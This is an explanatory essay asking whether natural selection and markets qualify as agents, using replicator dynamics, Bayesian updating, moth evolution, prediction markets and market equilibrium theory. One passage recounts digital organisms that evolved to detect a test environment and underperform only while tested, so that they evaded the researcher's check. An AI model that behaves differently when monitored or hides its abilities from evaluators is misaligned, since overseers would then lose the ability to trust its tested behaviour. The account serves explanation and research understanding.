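Biologists describe selection with a short formula, the replicator rule. If a type makes up a share p of the population and each of its members leaves w offspring on average, its share in the next generation is

p′ = p × w ÷ w̄,

where w is the type's fitness and w̄ is the mean fitness of the whole population. Suppose two types start at 50 percent each and have fitness 2 and 1. Then w̄ is 1.5, and the new shares are 0.5 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3 and 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3.

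Bayes' rule has the same form. The prior probability of a hypothesis replaces p, the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis replaces w, and the overall probability of the evidence replaces w̄. Someone who considers two hypotheses equally likely, and then observes something twice as probable under the first, should give them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The wet pavement example can also be restated as selection. If a hardy type makes up 20 percent of a population and survives the winter nine times in ten, while the rest survive one time in ten, it will make up 69 percent of the survivors, the same figure as the probability that it had rained.

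Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed the match between the replicator equation, which describes natural selection, and Bayesian updating. Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, defines Bayesian inference as any process that involves a Bayesian update. He concludes that natural selection is an example of inference and that inference is not confined to minds.

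The identity is real, but it supports much less than this suggests. Shalizi presents Bayesian updating as an especially simple case of the replicator rule, in which a type's fitness doesn't depend on how common the other types are, though in nature it often does. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, adds that the match holds only for infinitely large populations without mutation. Mutation requires a further step, which moves part of each type's share of the population to its mutants. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* pairs this with the step in which a statistician forecasts how a hidden quantity will change before the next observation. But mutations aren't forecasts, because to a first approximation they occur regardless of whether they will help.

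The formula also fits things that nobody would say can learn. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, uranium-235 and uranium-238. Over 704 million years, half of the uranium-235 decays but only about a tenth of the uranium-238, so their values of w are 0.5 and 0.9. If uranium-235 starts with a share of 1.3 percent, the replicator rule correctly gives today's share of 0.7 percent. Investors' shares of wealth can change by the same rule.

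Perfect Bayesian reasoning is not enough to make something an agent, because Bayes' rule only determines what to believe, and an agent must also want something.

The replicator rule is, if anything, evidence for the device view. An agent with the goal of filling the population with the fittest type would do so in one generation, so this goal predicts the right direction of change but the wrong speed. In the example above, the fitter type's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. Orseau and colleagues' compression test allows an agent to make mistakes at a fixed rate, but here the rate would have to fall from 1/3 to 1/5 to 1/9. The shortest way to specify that pattern is to write down the replicator rule, so selection looks like a device by this test.

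### When the trees turned black

The adaptation test gives a different result, and the peppered moth provides a natural experiment. The usual form is pale with dark specks. A dark form, which differs by a single gene, turned up in Manchester in 1848, and by 1895 about 98 percent of the moths there were dark. Coal smoke had killed the lichens on the trees and blackened the bark, so birds found the pale moths more easily. After Britain began passing clean air laws in 1956, the trees grew lighter again. In the geneticist Cyril Clarke's yearly samples from Caldy Common, near Liverpool, the dark form fell from above 90 percent around 1960 to below 20 percent in 1995.

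The replicator rule gives a rough idea of how strong the selection was. The odds went from 9 to 1 in favour of dark to 4 to 1 in favour of pale, a factor of 36. The moth has one generation a year, so this took about 35 generations, and 36^(1/35) is about 1.11. Pale moths must therefore have left about 11 percent more offspring per generation. (The real figure is a little different, because the moths interbreed and the gene for dark wings is dominant.)

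Some critics doubted that birds were responsible. To answer them, the biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths near Cambridge over six years and watched what became of them. After his death, Cook, Grant and colleagues published the results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). They calculated that a dark moth was about 10 percent less likely than a pale one to survive each day, and concluded that this was enough to explain the decline in dark moths.

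To apply the test, let one variable be the colour of a moth and another the number of offspring it leaves. The mechanism behind a new moth's colour is the mix of colours in the population. The mechanism behind reproduction is how the number of offspring depends on colour, which the bark and the birds determine. Soot changed this second mechanism, cleaner air changed it back, and the mix of colours followed both times. We can therefore draw an arrow from the mechanism of reproduction to the mechanism of colour.

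Kenton and colleagues count colour as a decision only if this is a terminal edge. The response must survive when reproduction has no further effects, and it does, since the mix of colours would follow the bark whether or not the extra caterpillars went on to strip the birches of their leaves. (This treats inheritance as the way the population learns, like the mouse's memory of where it found cheese. Someone who counted inheritance as one more effect of reproduction would cut it too, and the mix would then never change.)

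The response must also vanish when colour no longer affects anything, a condition that the river failed. Suppose we keep the moths in a cage without birds and draw lots to decide which of them breed. Whether each breeding moth then leaves two offspring or twenty, the mix of colours will not respond, and will change only through genetic drift, meaning luck. In a cage of 100 moths, half of them dark, drift typically moves the dark share by about 5 percentage points in a generation, and is equally likely to move it up or down.

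The test also separates ends from means. If birds ate moths only after the moths had bred, wing colour would stop evolving to match the bark. Escaping from birds is therefore a means, like the mouse's footing on the ice, and the procedure labels reproduction as the utility. Natural selection appears to pass the test, with the population as the agent, wing colour as its decision and reproduction as its goal.

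### A tray of salt and wax

A far simpler process also passes the test. If we repeatedly rinse a tray of mixed salt crystals and wax beads with water, the salt dissolves and the wax remains. If we rinse a fresh tray with petrol instead, the wax dissolves and the salt remains. If we remove grains at random from a dry tray, the proportions change only by chance.

In the test's terms, a grain's material is the decision, the mix of materials is the policy, and lasting is the utility. When what makes a grain last changes, the mix changes to match. This happens whether or not the surviving grains have any further effect, but it stops once a grain's material has no effect on how long it lasts. By the same reasoning as for the moths, the tray is an agent that wants its grains to last.

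Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only decisions have incoming terminal edges. They describe this as a weak form of a common principle in causal modelling, that the mechanisms of nature don't respond to one another. For example, the law that links altitude to air temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. The principle fails for moths and for the tray, because in both cases the make-up of a collection depends on how its members' features affect them. We therefore can't use their theorem to determine whether selection makes decisions.

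Once the water has removed all the salt from the tray, rinsing with petrol won't bring it back. A moth population, by contrast, can regrow the rarer form from a few survivors, and mutation can occasionally recreate a form that has died out. Repeatedly reversing the conditions would therefore distinguish the two, but it would only show that the population can keep adapting, not that it has a goal.

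### Does selection maximize fitness?

If selection did have a goal, mean fitness would be the obvious candidate. The geneticist R. A. Fisher (1930), in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, seemed to provide the mathematics. His fundamental theorem equates the rate at which fitness increases with the genetic variance in fitness. In the simplest case, where organisms reproduce by copying themselves and each type has a fixed fitness, it becomes

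change in w̄ = Var(w) ÷ w̄.

For two equally common types with fitness 2 and 1, the mean fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the mean should rise by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, and it does rise from 1.5 to 1.67. Because a variance can't be negative, mean fitness never falls under these conditions.

The formula assumes no mutation and a population large enough for chance effects to average out. In sexual populations, only the part of the variance due to the average effects of individual genes counts. Fisher's own theorem covers only the change that selection causes directly while the environment stays the same, and his "environment" includes the other members of the population.

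Iacovacci shows that when fitnesses are fixed and offspring can mutate, the change in mean fitness is the selection term above plus a term for the average effect of mutations on fitness. Suppose a tenth of the fitter type's offspring mutate into the other type. In the first generation, selection adds 0.17 to mean fitness and mutation subtracts 0.07. The two terms eventually cancel, with the fitter type at 80 percent of the population and mean fitness at 1.8, so selection never raises the mean to 2.

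Mutation only holds mean fitness below its maximum, but selection can steadily lower it if fitness depends on how common each type is. In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 offspring each and two defectors get 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. In a population with 90 percent cooperators who meet at random, a cooperator gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average and a defector gets 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Mean fitness is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. Defectors do better at every mix, so under the replicator rule they take over and mean fitness falls to 1.

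| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness | MEG per birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 | 0.65 |

Fisher's theorem still holds here. After one generation, 84 percent of the population are cooperators. If cooperators still got 2.7 and defectors 4.6, mean fitness would have risen to 3.00, an increase of exactly Var(w) ÷ w̄. But everyone does worse with more defectors around, so the actual mean is 2.82. The theorem correctly describes one contribution of selection to the change in mean fitness, but the same selection also changes the population, which can lower mean fitness by more than that contribution raises it.

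The last column of the table gives the population's score on MEG, MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Each birth counts as a choice between producing a cooperator or a defector, and mean fitness is the utility. In generation 2, the best predictor gives cooperators a probability of 0.75, so the score is ln 2 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 0.13 nats. Because reversing a goal doesn't change the score, the population seems to be directed first toward high fitness, then toward nothing, then toward low fitness. The replicator rule didn't change, so the score reflects the current mix of types and not the direction in which selection is moving it.

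The attractor test gives a steadier answer. A population with even a few defectors ends up consisting almost entirely of defectors, and it returns to that state if someone adds cooperators. The process is therefore a robust optimizing system by this test, although its target is the mix with the lowest mean fitness.

We can still find a quantity that the process minimizes. Harper proved that, for stable mixtures of types, a measure of the information distance between the population and the stable state shrinks every generation once the population is close enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding measure is minus the logarithm of the defectors' share, and it falls from 2.3 to almost zero. But we have to know the stable state to write this measure down, and a thrown stone's action has the same problem.

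Selection may not have a stable target. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three throat colours, each with its own way of getting mates. Orange males displace blue ones, blue males keep out yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones. When one type is common, the type that beats it has an advantage, so each colour becomes common in turn. The population isn't heading for any one mix of colours, though an analyst could still apply the attractor test by treating the whole cycle as the target.

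### The defenders' agent is the organism

Biologists who use the language of goals know about these examples, and the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner thinks the examples miss the point. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), he argues that Fisher's theorem is important because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and its own fitness as what it is trying to maximize, not because it shows that adaptation is perfect. A biologist can calculate the best trait for that goal and derive a testable prediction from it without believing that any real trait has reached the optimum, just as physicists can use point masses without believing that real objects are points.

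Where relatives interact, Gardner replaces fitness with inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by how closely they are related to it. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma every individual now plays half its games with its own type, as might happen among close relatives, and the other half at random. In a population with 90 percent cooperators, a cooperator gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.7 = 2.85 offspring and a defector gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.80. Cooperators slowly take over, and the mean number of offspring rises to 3. An observer who considered only what a cooperator gives up in each game would have predicted that defectors would take over.

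The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to make the link between selection and maximization exact. In his Formal Darwinism project, he compares the equations for gene frequencies with a problem in which an organism chooses among the available traits to maximize some quantity, and proves connections between the two. For example, if every organism has the best available trait, selection has nothing left to change, and no possible mutant would spread. But a population may never reach such a state, and the state may not be a good one. The population of defectors in the original prisoner's dilemma is in such a state, because each defector is doing as well as it can given what the others do. Yet all of them would have three times as many offspring if they all cooperated.

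Okasha examined Fisher's theorem and Grafen's project and, by Wilson's account, concluded that theory gives no general reason to expect selection to maximize fitness. Whether a given trait is well adapted is an empirical question. Veit reports that Okasha also replied to Gardner, saying that Gardner had read his own agenda into Fisher.

Gardner's defence seems sound for his purpose, since treating organisms as if they had goals generates predictions that biologists can check. But it defends only the view of the organism as an agent. It doesn't support the idea that selection is an agent, and the prisoner's dilemma counts against that idea. The adaptation test also fits this reading, since the moths' colours responded to how well one colour reproduced compared with the other. Selection for relative reproductive success can leave every member of a population worse off.

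### Search without foresight

Like an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, natural selection tries out a huge number of options, but no part of a moth population contains an objective for scoring them. The only evaluation is that moths with the wrong colour leave fewer offspring. Natural selection is therefore not an optimizer by the internal-search criterion, although Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy for a training process, with the human brain as the optimizer it produced.

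Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to Hubinger and colleagues, argued that people use the word "optimizer" for two different kinds of system. A selection process, such as a search program, goes through several possibilities and picks one. A control process, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, acts as events unfold and cannot go back and try another action. Demski illustrated the distinction with examples but did not define it formally.

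Natural selection mostly belongs with the search programs, and Yudkowsky's measure of optimization suits it well. A type that starts as one individual in a million and takes over the population has gone through about 20 bits of selection. With a 10 percent advantage in each generation, it needs about 145 generations to reach half the population. Unlike a search program, though, natural selection works only on real organisms, so each failure is an organism that dies or has no young. It is also like a control process in that it can't go back to an earlier population and start again.

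Natural selection's lack of foresight measurably slows improvements that require a harmful first step. Biologists call this obstacle a fitness valley. Suppose either of two mutations alone lowers an organism's fitness from 1 to 0.9, but both together raise it to 1.2. If each mutation occurs once in a million births, the population will contain only about 20 single mutants per million, because selection removes them nearly as fast as they arise. In a population of a million, one of them will acquire the second mutation about once in 50,000 generations. A breeder who knew these numbers could fill the population with single mutants, accept the temporary loss of fitness, and expect the second mutation within a generation or so.

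Natural selection can't accept a harmful change now for the sake of a later advantage. A population sometimes acquires two mutations that help together even though the first is harmful alone, but it does so by luck, especially if it is small enough for drift to make the first mutation common. The advantage has no effect until some organism has both mutations. The nerve to a giraffe's voice box illustrates the result. It runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. The route was short in fish, which have no neck. As necks grew longer, lengthening the nerve slightly was always a smaller change than rerouting it.

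In this respect, natural selection is like the thermostat that compares the effects of "on" and "off". It may respond very well to what variants have actually done, but nothing in it predicts what a variant would do.

### Organisms that played dead

Adaptation of this kind can produce behaviour that looks like careful planning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects stories from researchers whose simulations surprised them. One concerns Charles Ofria, who works with digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for room in a computer's memory. They can speed up their copying by doing simple calculations on numbers the system gives them.

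Ofria wanted to study evolution without improvements in copying speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the simulation and measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment. If it copied itself faster than its parent, he deleted it. The speeds should have stayed level, but they kept rising.

He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers and to copy at full speed otherwise. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds still went up, because organisms now performed the useful calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them at random half the time had an even chance of appearing slow during its test, and if it passed, it could speed up later.

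An organism needed only a rule such as "if these numbers arrive, stop" to look as if it knew about the test and was hiding its abilities. It had no representation of Ofria, the test or deletion. Mutation produced many rules, and Ofria's procedure, which was meant to stop fast copying, deleted the organisms that copied quickly under test. It therefore selected for organisms that copied quickly only outside the test. When Ofria changed the inputs, the population adapted to the new test in the same way, again without any organism needing to foresee it.

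He finally succeeded by following each lineage in the main environment and removing any organism as soon as it copied itself faster than its ancestors had. Because there was no separate test, there was no longer a difference in conditions that a rule could depend on.

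## Is a market an agent?

Unlike natural selection, a market is made up of parts that nearly everyone accepts as agents. Buyers and sellers have goals and make plans, so the question is whether the market also has a goal of its own.

Economists usually describe a market as a feedback system. The price of a good rises when people want more of it than there is, and falls when they want less. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, writes this as

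dp/dt = f(p),

where p is the price and f(p) is the excess demand, the amount people want at that price minus the amount available. Suppose growers bring 40 kilos of apples to market and buyers want 100 − 10p kilos. At a price of 2 there is a shortage of 40 kilos, so the price goes up. At 8 there is a surplus of 20, so it goes down. It settles at 6, the equilibrium price, where excess demand is zero.

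Like a thermostat, the market closes a gap, but nobody chose the price of 6 the way someone chooses a thermostat's setting. If frost destroys half the apples, the price settles at 8 instead.

Economists have treated the market as a player. In *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, Debreu (1975) outlines a proof that some set of prices makes demand equal supply for every good. He describes the economy as a group of agents who react to one another, one of which is "the impersonal market". This player picks the prices that maximize the total value of the current excess demand, so it gives a positive price only to the goods with the largest excess demand. When no player has a reason to change its choice, there are no shortages.

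This makes the market an agent only by stipulation. The rule "raise the price of what is scarce" describes the same player just as briefly, without giving it a goal. We can look separately for something like beliefs and something like a goal to find out whether a real market is more than a device.

### A price that learns

The best case for beliefs is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. We can read a price of $0.60 as a probability of 60 percent. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what such a price does if every trader follows the Kelly rule, a betting strategy that makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. A trader who gives the event a probability p, when the price is P, bets this fraction of their wealth:

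- (p − P) ÷ (1 − P) on the event, if p is above P
- (P − p) ÷ P against it, if p is below P.

Suppose two traders have $600 each. Ana gives the event a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.4. At a price of 0.6, Ana bets half her money, and her $300 buys 500 shares. Ben bets a third of his. His $200 buys 500 shares, at $0.40 each, that pay out if the event doesn't happen. The two sides match, so 0.6 is the equilibrium price. It is also the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth, and Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of traders.

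If the event happens, Ana has $800 and Ben has $400. Their shares of the total wealth are now 2/3 and 1/3, so the next price is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.67. If it doesn't happen, Ana has $300, Ben has $900, and the next price is 0.5.

Suppose an observer thinks that either Ana or Ben has the right probability and considers the two equally likely. After the event happens, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3 that Ana had the right one, which is exactly her share of the wealth. Although neither trader has changed their mind, the market has learned by moving money from Ben to Ana, just as the replicator rule changes the mix of types in a population.

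Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. If the penalty for each prediction is −ln of the probability it gave to what actually happened, the market's total penalty is never more than

(total penalty of trader i) + ln (1 ÷ trader i's initial share of the wealth)

for any trader i. With two equally rich traders, the market can do worse than the better one by at most ln 2, or 0.69, however many rounds they play. In a simulation with 100 traders whose beliefs were spread at random between 0 and 1, the price closely tracked how often the event had happened so far.

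The guarantee is about the best trader, though, and the best trader may be wrong. Suppose the event really happens 60 percent of the time. Ana and Ben's first price is exactly right, but the market will not stay there. The logarithm of Ana's wealth relative to Ben's changes on average by

0.6 × ln (0.8 ÷ 0.4) + 0.4 × ln (0.2 ÷ 0.6) = −0.024

per round. Over thousands of rounds Ben ends up with nearly all the money, and the price approaches 0.4. A Bayesian who was certain that either Ana or Ben was right would make the same mistake.

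The match with Bayes' rule also depends on how people bet. Many gamblers cut their risk by betting only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. When the simulated traders bet a fifth of the recommended amount, the price kept fluctuating, as if the market gave less and less weight to older events.

Still, under the right conditions the price behaves very much like a rational belief, and Beygelzimer and colleagues refer to the market's "composite agent". But natural selection also matches Bayes' rule, and that wasn't enough to make it an agent. To be an agent, a market would also need a goal.

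### A weighted sum of everyone's utilities

The economist Takashi Negishi found a candidate for the goal in 1960. He proved that, under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium divides the available goods among people in the way that maximizes

W = a₁ × u₁ + a₂ × u₂ + …,

where u₁ is the first person's utility, u₂ the second's, and so on. Each person's weight, a, is 1 divided by the amount that an extra unit of income would add to their utility. An extra pound usually means less to the rich, so they get larger weights.

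A market with two traders shows where the weights come from. The traders, Alice and Bob, are adapted from *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) by the AI researcher Nate Soares. Alice prefers peppers and Bob prefers mushrooms. If p and m are the numbers of peppers and mushrooms a trader has, Alice's utility is 2 ln p + ln m and Bob's is ln p + 2 ln m. They have 18 peppers and 18 mushrooms between them.

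| What Alice owns at first | Alice ends up with | Bob ends up with | Price of a pepper | Weights, Alice : Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the peppers | 12 peppers, 6 mushrooms | 6 peppers, 12 mushrooms | 1 mushroom | 1 : 1 |
| All the peppers and half the mushrooms | 16 peppers, 12 mushrooms | 2 peppers, 6 mushrooms | 1.5 mushrooms | 4 : 1 |

Both rows have the same people, tastes and total supply. Only the ownership differs, and this difference changes what the market maximizes.

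Negishi's theorem bears on the compression test and on MEG, which both measure how well a utility function predicts what a system does. Once we know the weights, W predicts the final division of goods perfectly. But we normally have to work out the equilibrium before we can find the weights. The action of a thrown stone has the same drawback.

The theorem doesn't imply that any part of the market calculates W, and in most markets nothing does. Wholesale electricity is an exception in many regions. Power companies and their customers send bids to an operator, whose software searches for the schedule with the greatest total gains from trade according to those bids. That software is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' internal-search criterion. An apple market that reaches a similar result through haggling doesn't meet this criterion, although each haggler may.

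### Three reasonable people, one unreasonable total

Negishi's W depends on what each person gets. A stricter standard would require a utility function that depends only on the totals, so that the whole market behaves like a single large consumer, which economists call a representative agent.

Chiappori and Ekeland, in *Individual Excess Demands*, list three properties that together fully characterize what one consumer with a utility function will buy. First, the consumer buys the same amounts if all prices and the consumer's income double. Second, the consumer spends the whole budget. Third, the consumer's purchases satisfy the Slutsky conditions, which restrict how purchases respond to a price change when income is adjusted just enough to make up for it. For example, a consumer compensated for a price rise must not buy more of the good that became more expensive.

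The first two properties survive when we add many consumers together, but the third may not. Sonnenschein's *Market Excess Demand Functions* (1972) showed that at any set of prices, a market of utility maximizers can have any excess demands, changing at any rates, so long as their total value is zero. Rolf Mantel and Debreu extended this in 1974 to what economists now call the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem. If a continuous rule assigns an excess demand to every good, depends only on relative prices, and always gives excess demands with a total value of zero, then some economy of ordinary consumers follows that rule exactly, as long as no price is too close to zero. That economy needs no more consumers than there are goods.

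In an example economy that Scarf invented, one person owns a unit of bread and wants equal amounts of bread and cheese. Another owns a unit of cheese and wants equal amounts of cheese and wine. A third owns a unit of wine and wants equal amounts of wine and bread.

If all three goods cost 1, each person keeps half a unit and swaps the other half, so total demand is one unit of each good. If bread instead costs 1, cheese 2 and wine 3, the bread owner has an income of 1. A unit each of bread and cheese costs 3, so the bread owner wants a third of a unit of each. By the same reasoning, the cheese owner wants 2/5 of a unit each of cheese and wine, and the wine owner wants 3/4 of a unit each of wine and bread.

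| Prices of bread, cheese, wine | Total demand | Its cost at prices 1, 1, 1 | Its cost at prices 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.08, 0.73, 1.15 | 2.97 | 6.00 |

A single consumer who chose like this would contradict themselves. At equal prices they would pick the first basket even though the second was cheaper, so they prefer the first. At the other prices the baskets cost the same, and they would pick the second. No utility function over the totals predicts both choices, so none can give this market a perfect MEG score. To predict its demand at every price, we have to describe the three people separately, and in the compression test a long description counts against treating the market as a single agent.

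The theorem shows that this trouble can arise, not that it usually does. The economist W. M. Gorman worked out when it cannot. Total demand matches that of a single consumer, however income is distributed, if two conditions hold at any given prices. Each person's spending on every good must rise in a straight line with income, and the slope for each good must be the same for everyone. If an extra £10 adds £2 to one household's spending on food, it must add £2 to every other household's. Moving money between people then leaves total demand unchanged, and the market behaves like one agent with a short utility function.

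Real households don't meet these conditions, since a poor family normally spends more of an extra £10 on food than a millionaire does. Under a weaker condition, everyone buys goods in proportions that don't depend on their income, and everyone's share of total income stays fixed. The market then also acts like a single consumer, but a different one for each distribution of income. Scarf's economy meets the first half of this condition but not the second, because a rise in the price of bread makes the owner of the bread richer.

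### Prices that never settle

Scarf designed his economy to answer a different question, whether prices that start away from equilibrium reach it. The attractor test checks the same thing.

Prices in this economy never settle. Suppose bread is expensive. Its owner is rich and buys more cheese, which raises the price of cheese. The cheese's owner is now rich and buys more wine, and then the wine's owner buys more bread. Each good becomes expensive in turn, and the cycle repeats.

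In the proof, the prices p₁, p₂ and p₃ each change at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good. Because the total value of excess demand is always zero, p₁² + p₂² + p₃² never changes. In this economy, p₁ × p₂ × p₃ doesn't change either. If the squares add up to 3, the only equilibrium is at prices of 1, 1 and 1, where the product is 1. Any other starting prices with the same sum of squares have a smaller product, and since the product can't change, they never reach equilibrium.

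This market fails the attractor test even if we treat a whole cycle of prices as the target, as the test allows. Each starting point has its own cycle, and when a disturbance moves prices to another cycle, they have no tendency to return. A satellite nudged into a new orbit fails the test for the same reason.

The tastes in this example are extreme, because nobody will accept a little less cheese in exchange for a little more bread. Scarf therefore gave further examples with more flexible tastes and holdings, in which prices that start near equilibrium move away from it and never settle. He thought instability was probably quite common but could not say exactly which markets have it.

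He also listed the cases in which mathematicians had already proved that prices converge. Prices always converge if there is only one consumer or only two goods, so Alice and Bob's market passes. They also converge if a rise in the price of any good increases the excess demand for every other good, as when people who find tea too expensive switch to coffee.

Scarf suggested that the fault might lie in the assumed rule for how prices change. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that the same equilibrium can be stable under one rule and unstable under another. But the cycles are not just an artefact of the equation. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports on a laboratory version of Scarf's economy, in which people traded by calling out offers. The average price in each period converged when the model predicted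 convergence, and when the model predicted a cycle, the average price moved around it in the predicted direction.

Some markets therefore pass the attractor test and others fail it. Those that pass are also fairly easy to retarget. In the apple market, a tax of 1 per kilo on buyers lowers the price that growers receive from 6 to 5, and the market will return to 5 after a disturbance as reliably as it returned to 6. The tax is a market's closest equivalent to a thermostat's dial, and someone outside the market has to set it.

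### Who is adapting?

Kenton and colleagues introduce the adaptation test with the example of a firm that would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

Economists recognized the importance of this kind of response long before the test existed. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticized the large statistical models that governments used to predict the effects of their policies. The models treated people's behaviour as a fixed rule that one could estimate from past data. Lucas argued that the rule itself depends on policy. In simplified form,

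y = F(x, θ(λ)),

where x is what the government does in a given year, y is how the economy responds, λ is the policy that the government follows year after year, and θ describes how people behave. A change in λ changes θ, so old estimates of θ no longer apply.

Suppose a government sent every household a single payment of £100, and the average household spent £10 of it and saved the rest. If the government paid £100 every year instead, people who expected the money could safely spend nearly all of it. An economist who assumed from the single payment that annual spending would rise by £10 could therefore underestimate the increase.

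In the terms of the adaptation test, λ and θ are mechanism variables, and Lucas drew an arrow from λ to θ. His critique treats an economy's response to a lasting change in policy as a sign that the economy contains agents. These may be only the households and firms, or there may also be a higher-level agent.

Merchants buy grain in autumn and store it until spring, when it is scarce. If the government announces that it will sell cheap grain every spring, the autumn price falls too. In a model that contains only the two prices, the autumn price seems to be responding to the expected spring price.

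When we add the merchants' bids to the model, we see that the merchants bid differently than before, but their bids determine the price in the same way. We could confirm this by replacing every merchant with a clerk who follows last year's bidding rules, because the autumn price would then not respond to the announcement. Leaving out the bids makes the price look like the decision, just as leaving out the mouse's move in Kenton and colleagues' example makes the square where the mouse ends up look like the decision. The response of grain prices is evidence of agents within the market and gives no reason to count the market as another agent.

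A prediction market is harder to dismiss, because its traders are already like the clerks. Ana and Ben never revise their beliefs or betting rules, yet the market as a whole adapts. If the event becomes more frequent, money flows to Ana and the price rises.

However, the test also requires that the response disappear when the price has no effects. Suppose a bookmaker with ample funds takes every bet at a price of 0.5, whatever the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs, so that the average has no influence on anything. Ana bets $360 of her $600 on the event, and Ben bets $120 of his $600 against it. If the event happens, Ana has $960 and Ben has $480. Their shares are again 2/3 and 1/3, and the average moves from 0.6 to 0.67, as before.

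The average belief keeps updating exactly as before, so the procedure doesn't label it a decision. That seems right, because a belief should follow the evidence whether or not anyone acts on it. So the market has something that works like a belief, and the adaptation test doesn't misclassify it as a goal.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Another argument for calling markets agents is that they are hard to exploit. According to what AI researchers call coherence arguments, a system either acts as if it maximizes a utility function or wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, minus the payments. Nobody can exploit a large financial market this way for long, so perhaps it maximizes a utility function.

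The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a system can avoid being exploited without having a utility function. His argument can be illustrated by a committee of two that changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so they keep whichever topping they already have. No series of trades can return them to their original order at a loss, but no utility function over toppings describes their choices. If one topping had a higher utility, the committee would switch to it from the other. If the utilities were equal, a small improvement to the topping they don't have, such as extra cheese, would make them switch, but it doesn't.

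Wentworth regards a market as a committee of this kind. A market also has a hidden state, which is who owns what. Alice and Bob's two markets each contain 18 peppers and 18 mushrooms. If an outsider offers them a pepper for 1.25 mushrooms, Alice will accept in the market where she is rich, because a pepper is worth 1.5 mushrooms to her there. In the other market a pepper is worth only 1 mushroom to either of them, so both decline. No utility function over the totals can describe both choices, because it would have to rank 19 peppers and 16.75 mushrooms both above and below 18 of each.

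But an outsider still can't exploit them. Every trade they accept makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off, so no series of trades can bring them both back to where they started, but with fewer goods.

Soares objected that the market's preferences might simply be about who gets what, as in Negishi's W, and not about totals. Wentworth had a reply to this. Suppose that someone makes two offers:

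- Alice gives up 1 pepper and Bob receives 2 mushrooms.
- Alice receives 3 peppers and Bob gives up 2 mushrooms.

Alice vetoes one offer and Bob vetoes the other. If they had accepted both, they would have gained 2 peppers without giving anything up. A system that passes up a guaranteed gain like this doesn't maximize any utility function that values peppers.

Soares answered that sensible people would accept both offers, and then Alice would give Bob one of the extra peppers. This persuaded Wentworth that his argument had been wrong because it left out contracts.

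### What a contract can do

Wentworth and David Lorell developed the new argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using themselves as the example committee. The table gives their utilities for three pizzas, with the sums added.

| Pizza | Wentworth | Lorell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose half the time they have mushroom and can switch to anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can switch to pepperoni. With their vetoes, they never switch, so Wentworth gets 1.5 on average and Lorell gets 2.

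Before Wentworth and Lorell know which offer will come, they can sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. They then get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which is worth 2 to Wentworth and 2.5 to Lorell. The chance of anchovy is the same as before, and pepperoni has replaced mushroom.

If the two offers aren't equally likely, the contract needs a lottery. Suppose they start with anchovy three times out of four. If Lorell always gave up his veto, they would end up with anchovy less often than he would accept. So he gives it up with probability 1/3, which keeps the chance of anchovy at 3/4 and replaces the 1/4 chance of mushroom with a 1/4 chance of pepperoni.

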